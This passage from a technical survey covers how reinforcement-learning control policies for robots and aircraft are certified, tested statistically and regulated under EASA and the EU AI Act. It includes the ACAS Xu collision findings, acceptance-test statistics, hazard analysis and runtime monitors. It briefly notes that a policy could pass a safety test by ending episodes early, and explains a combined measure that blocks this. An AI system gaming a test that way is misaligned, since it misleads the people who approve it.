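$$h(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$$

for every state and for every action that a permitted perturbation can cause, provided $h$ is bounded or grows slowly enough. Applying the inequality again and again along a run shows that $h(s_0)$ is a lower bound on the expected return from $s_0$.

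Suppose the line-following robot loses one point per centimetre of distance from the line at every step. For γ = 0.99, the function $h(x) = -9.17\,|x| - 545$ satisfies the condition, up to rounding. Starting on the line, the robot therefore loses at most 545 points, which corresponds to an average distance of about 5.4 cm. This method doesn't require simulating the episode, because the condition involves only one step at a time. However, it requires finding $h$ and checking the condition in every state, using a model of the motion that includes its randomness. Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to serve as $h$.

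Certifying safety is harder with camera input because safety depends on where the robot is, not on the pixels. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) assumes a deterministic system whose true state is available during training. The policies learn to predict the true state from the input, and the certificate covers the safety of the true states under perturbed inputs. A simulator always provides the true state, but collecting it for a real robot requires additional sensors.

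### Safe decisions, unsafe flights

Research on ACAS Xu shows that proofs about single decisions can fall far short of a proof of safety. ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories about nearby aircraft: no conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a large table of scores for these options, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. The networks turn an observation into action scores as a DQN does, so the same methods of proof apply, even though the networks did not learn by trial and error.

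Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the *Reluplex* algorithm to check these networks against a set of rules. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. Reluplex splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only when it has to. It proved that several rules hold and found violations of others. Under one kind of rule, the network must not report "no conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

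A network can satisfy that rule and still cause a collision. If its advisories alternate every second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn, it never outputs that there is no conflict, but the aircraft keeps its average heading and flies into the intruder. Corsi and colleagues also found a policy that satisfied every standard rule but still had a collision risk.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that one run of a network gives the advice for a whole cell of states. They then worked backwards from collision states to find all earlier states that could lead to them. If this search never reached a permitted starting state, the rounded system would be safe. When it did reach one, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original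 networks, without rounding, also led to a collision.

The collisions occurred under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. They therefore did not depend on any perturbation. A certificate that no small sensor error changes the advice would not have prevented them, because it would only have guaranteed the same bad advice when a reading was slightly wrong.

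## Acceptance testing and the rules for approval before deployment

The ACAS Xu networks were proven to satisfy several rules but could still lead aircraft into collisions, so whoever approves a policy has to decide which evidence counts and how much is enough. European regulators increasingly expect developers to examine how a learned system reacts to small input changes, but generally let them choose how to measure the reaction and set the acceptable limit.

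### What the rules ask for

Four texts matter most. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a concept paper on the evidence it expects for machine learning in aviation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing the industry's own standard, outlines the draft. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure.

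| Text | Status in December 2026 | Covers reinforcement learning? | Measure of stability | Acceptable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance since March 2024 | no | developer chooses | developer chooses |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft | no | none in the committee's outline | none in the committee's outline |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | standard since 2023 | yes, if the policy is a neural network | several properties, including stability and sensitivity | none |
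| AI Act, Article 15 | in force, but not yet applicable | yes, if the system is high-risk | none | none |

EASA's paper goes into the most detail. Before training, the developer has to choose stability metrics and acceptable levels for them. The test perturbations have to represent the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the system has to handle. After training, the developer tests the model with disturbances such as sensor noise across that whole domain, including edge and corner cases. Another objective covers adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations.

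EASA also asks for an analysis of training stability, since a slightly different data set or random starting point can produce a different model. Stability could be hard to demonstrate for deep reinforcement learning, because the unsafe regions of the grid-world policies differed from one random seed to another.

Developers choose the metric, so two of them could meet the same objective with evidence that can't be compared. One might report that random noise of 1 cm changes a robot's action in 0.5% of states, and the other that a worst-case error of 2 cm reduces the return by a tenth. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

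Issue 02 of EASA's guidance leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. EASA (2026) added it in Proposed Issue 03, along with advanced automation that may run with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. The binding rules are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, which train on collected data, and will later extend to reinforcement learning. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the specifications to each area of aviation. Developers of learned control policies can therefore consult draft guidance, but EASA has no binding AI rules for reinforcement learning.

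The industry standard is also late. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue covers only supervised learning models that stop learning before deployment. A report on what reinforcement learning would require should follow by mid-2027.

Both aviation texts also limit how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no components at level A or B, and the draft standard sets the same limit. A policy that steers a passenger aircraft without an independent backup would exceed that limit.

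Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist inputs designed to mislead them. Developers must declare their system's accuracy and the metric used, but the article prescribes no metric for robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so the earlier date could apply to a policy that helps run a power grid.

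For aircraft and industrial robots, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the July regulation moved machinery into this part of the Act's product list. A later legal act will add the AI requirements to the machinery rules. Until then, according to the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EASA wrote its 2025 aviation proposal in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

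### Testing a policy from the outside

Without an official threshold, a buyer can set its own and test the policy against it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for a company whose supplier keeps the network secret. The buyer can send observations to the policy and read the actions it returns, but cannot see the weights, so it cannot use verifiers such as ProVe or any bound computed from the layers.

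An episode counts as a *unified failure* if the policy does not complete its task or if its safety violations exceed a budget. Combining the two prevents a policy from passing by ending every episode before anything can go wrong. The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, here 5%, and a confidence level, here 90%.
2. Choose a grid of disturbances. One grid combines sensor noise of 0%, 5% and 10% of each input's range with action noise of the same three sizes, which makes nine settings.
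3. Run 10,000 episodes in each setting, each from a new random start.
4. Count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The policy passes in that setting if the bound is at most 5%.

GS and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the settings in which a policy passes the test. They tried the test on three simulated tasks, with four policies for each: one from PPO, one from TRPO, and one from the "Lagrangian" version of each algorithm, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training to keep the average cost below a target. Even without noise, only two of the 12 policies passed. Training with a cost target did not guarantee that a policy would stay within budget. The PPO-Lagrangian policy for a simulated ant had a target of 25 but exceeded a cost budget of 100 in 80% of episodes.

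In the SafetyCar task, a simulated car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The table shows failure rates before and after adding 5% normally distributed sensor noise. The last column gives the unified failure rate with 5% action noise instead.

| Policy | Task not completed | Too many violations | Unified failure | Unified failure, action noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% → 70.1% | 19.5% → 14.6% | 19.5% → 74.5% | 19.6% |
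| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% → 83.1% | 3.7% → 18.5% | 13.7% → 85.7% | 14.0% |
| TRPO | 0% → 71.4% | 19.7% → 20.5% | 19.7% → 76.7% | 20.2% |

The policies were far more sensitive to errors in their observations than to errors in how the car carried out their commands. A 5% action error changes the car's motion slightly, and the policy can correct it after the next observation. A sensor error can change the command itself by much more than 5%. The PPO row also shows why the combined measure matters. Under sensor noise, excessive violations fell but the car failed to complete its task in most episodes, so a test that counted only excessive violations would have recorded an improvement.

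The test grid is too coarse to show how much sensor noise it takes for failures to begin. The lowest nonzero noise level is 5%, or 5 cm on a lidar with a range of one metre. PPO might start failing at 1% or not until 4%. Doubling the noise to 10% raised its unified failure rate only from 74.5% to 83.7%, so most of the increase in failures occurred somewhere below 5%. GS and colleagues describe the passing settings as a certified region, but the statistics cover only the tested points, so a policy that passed at 0% and 5% could still fail at 2.5%.

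The approved domain can also be narrower than it looks. In the SafetyPointGoal task, where a simpler robot has to reach a goal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy passed with action noise of up to 10% but failed at every tested level of sensor noise. With 10% action noise and 10% sensor noise together, it failed in 68% of episodes.

### Why 4.6% was not below 5%

On SafetyCar without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes, or 4.6%. It would have passed separate tests of task completion and violations, but failed the combined test because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%.

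The bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson method. Suppose a policy fails $k$ times in $N$ independent episodes. The upper bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

If the true failure rate were above $p$, so few failures would be even less likely. Unlike the usual normal approximation, the method is valid for small samples and for rates close to zero.

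For a single setting at 90% confidence, δ is 10%. With nine settings, a policy has nine chances to pass by luck, so GS and colleagues divide δ by nine, giving 1.1% per setting. Without this step, called the Bonferroni correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed instead of failing.

The correction is reasonable if the buyer wants to be 90% confident in all nine results together, but testing more kinds of noise makes each test harder to pass. Running more episodes compensates for this. With the same share of failures, about 16,000 episodes would have brought the corrected bound down to 5%. The buyer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because adding more after a narrow failure and stopping as soon as the policy passes gives the policy extra chances that the confidence level does not account for.

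GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm and task, from a single random seed. This is fine for an acceptance test, because the buyer receives one particular policy, but the results cannot show whether TRPO-Lagrangian generally produces more reliable policies than PPO.

The test also gives a lower bound on the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

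Here $\hat\mu$ is the average reward over the test episodes, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 1.1%, the square root is 0.015. For PPO on SafetyPointGoal with 5% action noise, the average was 26.45 and the lower bound was −273.54. The margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000 points, so the bound gives almost no information about a policy that averages about 26. Reducing the margin to one point by testing alone would take 900 million episodes. If the buyer could show that every episode earns between −50 and 50, the margin would shrink to 1.5 points with the existing data.

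### How many episodes a claim needs

The Clopper-Pearson bound has a simple form if the policy never fails. The probability of $N$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^N$, and setting it equal to δ gives

$$N = \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{2.3}{p} \quad\text{for } \delta = 10\%.$$

The table shows how many episodes without a single failure the buyer needs. The last column assumes 30-second episodes that run one after another.

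| Highest acceptable failure rate | Episodes for one setting | Episodes per setting for nine settings | Duration for one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 88 | 23 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 23,000 | about 45,000 | 8 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 2.3 billion | about 4.5 billion | 2,200 years |

The last row corresponds to EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, which expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours on average. Engineers demonstrate this by combining the failure rates of individual parts with redundancy, rather than by flying a billion hours. For software, they rely on a strict development process instead of assigning a probability to programming errors. A learned policy fits poorly into this scheme because engineers cannot trace each of its weights back to a written requirement.

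Running ten thousand simulators in parallel at normal speed would reduce the time for the last row to about 80 days, but the result would hold only for the simulated robot. Showing that the simulator is accurate enough to support a claim of one in a billion would need real-world evidence, which brings back the original problem.

Tests that use only the minimum number of episodes also reject many good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 1%, well within a 5% limit, completes 45 episodes without a failure only 64% of the time. If the buyer decides in advance to allow one failure, the minimum rises from 45 to 77 episodes, but the larger test makes it easier to distinguish a policy that fails in 1% of episodes from one that fails in 5%.

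All these figures are valid only if the test episodes are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand runs in one arena provide little evidence about how a policy will perform in another. A buyer worried about calibration would also need tests in which the sensor error stays constant throughout each episode.

### Deciding what to perturb

A statistical test covers only the disturbances on its list. Engineers can compile that list systematically through hazard analysis, which starts from the accidents that must not happen. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established form of hazard analysis, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and look for commands that could be dangerous. A policy that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no separate parts to show in the diagram. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement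 Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, therefore adapted STPA into a version called RL-STPA.

Engineers first divide the policy's task into subtasks. For a drone, these might be taking off, flying towards the target, avoiding an obstacle and landing. For each subtask, they consider four ways the policy could be unsafe: it might not give a necessary command, give a command in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. When the drone is avoiding an obstacle, for example, turning half a second late may be as dangerous as not turning.

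Perturbation tests then show which of these errors occur. Senczyszyn and colleagues list sensor and action noise, missing information, delayed inputs and changes in the environment. They demonstrated the method on a drone that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The drone succeeded in 100% of runs under normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%.

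These are large changes in the environment, so the published figures do not show how the drone reacts to small sensor errors. They are also less precise than they look, because the percentages could come from as few as 20 runs per condition. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% at 90% confidence. Training with wind could also have affected flights in calm air or near the new obstacle, and only repeating those tests would reveal this.

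RL-STPA is most useful for connecting a disturbance to an accident. A noise grid shows that a policy fails at a certain noise level, while the hazard analysis helps engineers ask which command was wrong and when. That can lead to a countermeasure other than retraining. Senczyszyn and colleagues mention changing the reward and restricting the system's use, such as by keeping the drone on the ground in strong wind. Engineers still have to define the subtasks by hand, and the analysis will not include accidents that nobody thought of.

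### Combining the evidence

No single method covers everything, so developers can assemble a *safety case*, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the Turtlebot, one such claim could be that the robot will never drive forward into a stationary obstacle.

The argument starts by defining the operating domain, which might be a flat floor with stationary obstacles and lidar errors of at most 2 cm, including any constant offset. The domain also has to exclude obstacles, such as chair legs, that can fit between two lidar beams without being detected. The gap between beams is 9.6 cm wide at a distance of 18.5 cm. The operator would have to keep chairs out of the area or add another sensor, because improving the policy cannot make it react to something it does not observe.

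A proof can cover lidar errors for obstacles that the beam ahead detects. The robot must not drive forward when the true distance ahead is between 13.5 and 18.5 cm. With errors of up to 2 cm, the reading could be anywhere from 11.5 to 20.5 cm. If a verifier shows that the policy never selects forward for any reading in this range, whatever the other inputs, then no error of up to 2 cm can make the robot drive into an obstacle at that distance.

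Closed-loop tests have to show that the robot also reaches its target. They can include noise, constant offsets and the left-right loops that Amir and colleagues found. They cover effects that the proof leaves out, such as a wheel slip that carries the robot further than 5 cm. Testers should also start extra runs near inputs that a verifier or a search has identified as dangerous, and report the results of these runs separately.

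Both the proof and the tests depend on lidar errors staying within 2 cm. A *runtime monitor*, a separate program that runs alongside the policy, can check this. After a 5 cm step towards a flat wall, the reading ahead should fall by 5 cm. Two errors of up to 2 cm each can change this by at most 4 cm, so a fall of less than 1 cm or more than 9 cm means that the error has exceeded its limit or the wheels have slipped. The monitor can then stop the robot. It cannot detect a constant offset, which affects both readings equally and cancels out, but a daily check against a wall at a known distance would.

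Stopping is safe for a small robot in a warehouse, but an aircraft needs a backup controller that can take over. A monitor can stop the robot unnecessarily, so tests should cover the complete system with the monitor switched on.

A backup or monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the policy creates a dangerous situation in one in 1,000 episodes and the monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous situations. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens once in a million episodes. Demonstrating that combined rate directly at 90% confidence takes about 2.3 million trials without a failure, while demonstrating each of the two separate rates takes about 2,300. However, the confidence that both rates hold may then be as low as 80%.

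The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that dangerous situations and monitor failures are independent. If a dirty lens causes a tenth of the dangerous situations and also keeps the monitor from detecting them, the accident rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. The assumption is more plausible if the monitor uses a different sensor from the policy, such as a contact switch or an ultrasonic rangefinder. Engineers should still test faults that could affect both the policy and the monitor.

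Operators also need to know when conditions go beyond those covered by the original tests. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the Turtlebot, more frequent stops by the monitor could be an early sign that the lidar is wearing out.

### When the policy changes

Test results and proofs apply to one set of weights, and further training can move the unsafe regions. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes systems that continue to learn in service. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster on a robot's computer. Even this small change could reverse the choice between two actions with close scores, and EASA expects developers to check how such changes affect the model's behaviour.

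For a new version of the policy, the operating domain, hazard analysis and list of safety rules usually remain valid, and the proofs and simulated tests can be repeated automatically. Earlier counterexamples are useful as a quick check, but they cannot replace new tests because the developer may have trained the new version on them. For the same reason, EASA warns that returning to training after a failed test may make the test data unusable and require a new, independent set. In reinforcement learning, that could mean new arenas and kinds of disturbance as well as new random starts.

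Repeated submissions weaken a statistical test even if every episode is new. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 10% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. If a supplier submits ten versions with this failure rate, on average one of them will pass. A buyer who expects up to ten versions can divide δ by ten, as GS and colleagues divide it by nine for their noise settings. Each version then has to complete 90 episodes without a failure instead of 45.
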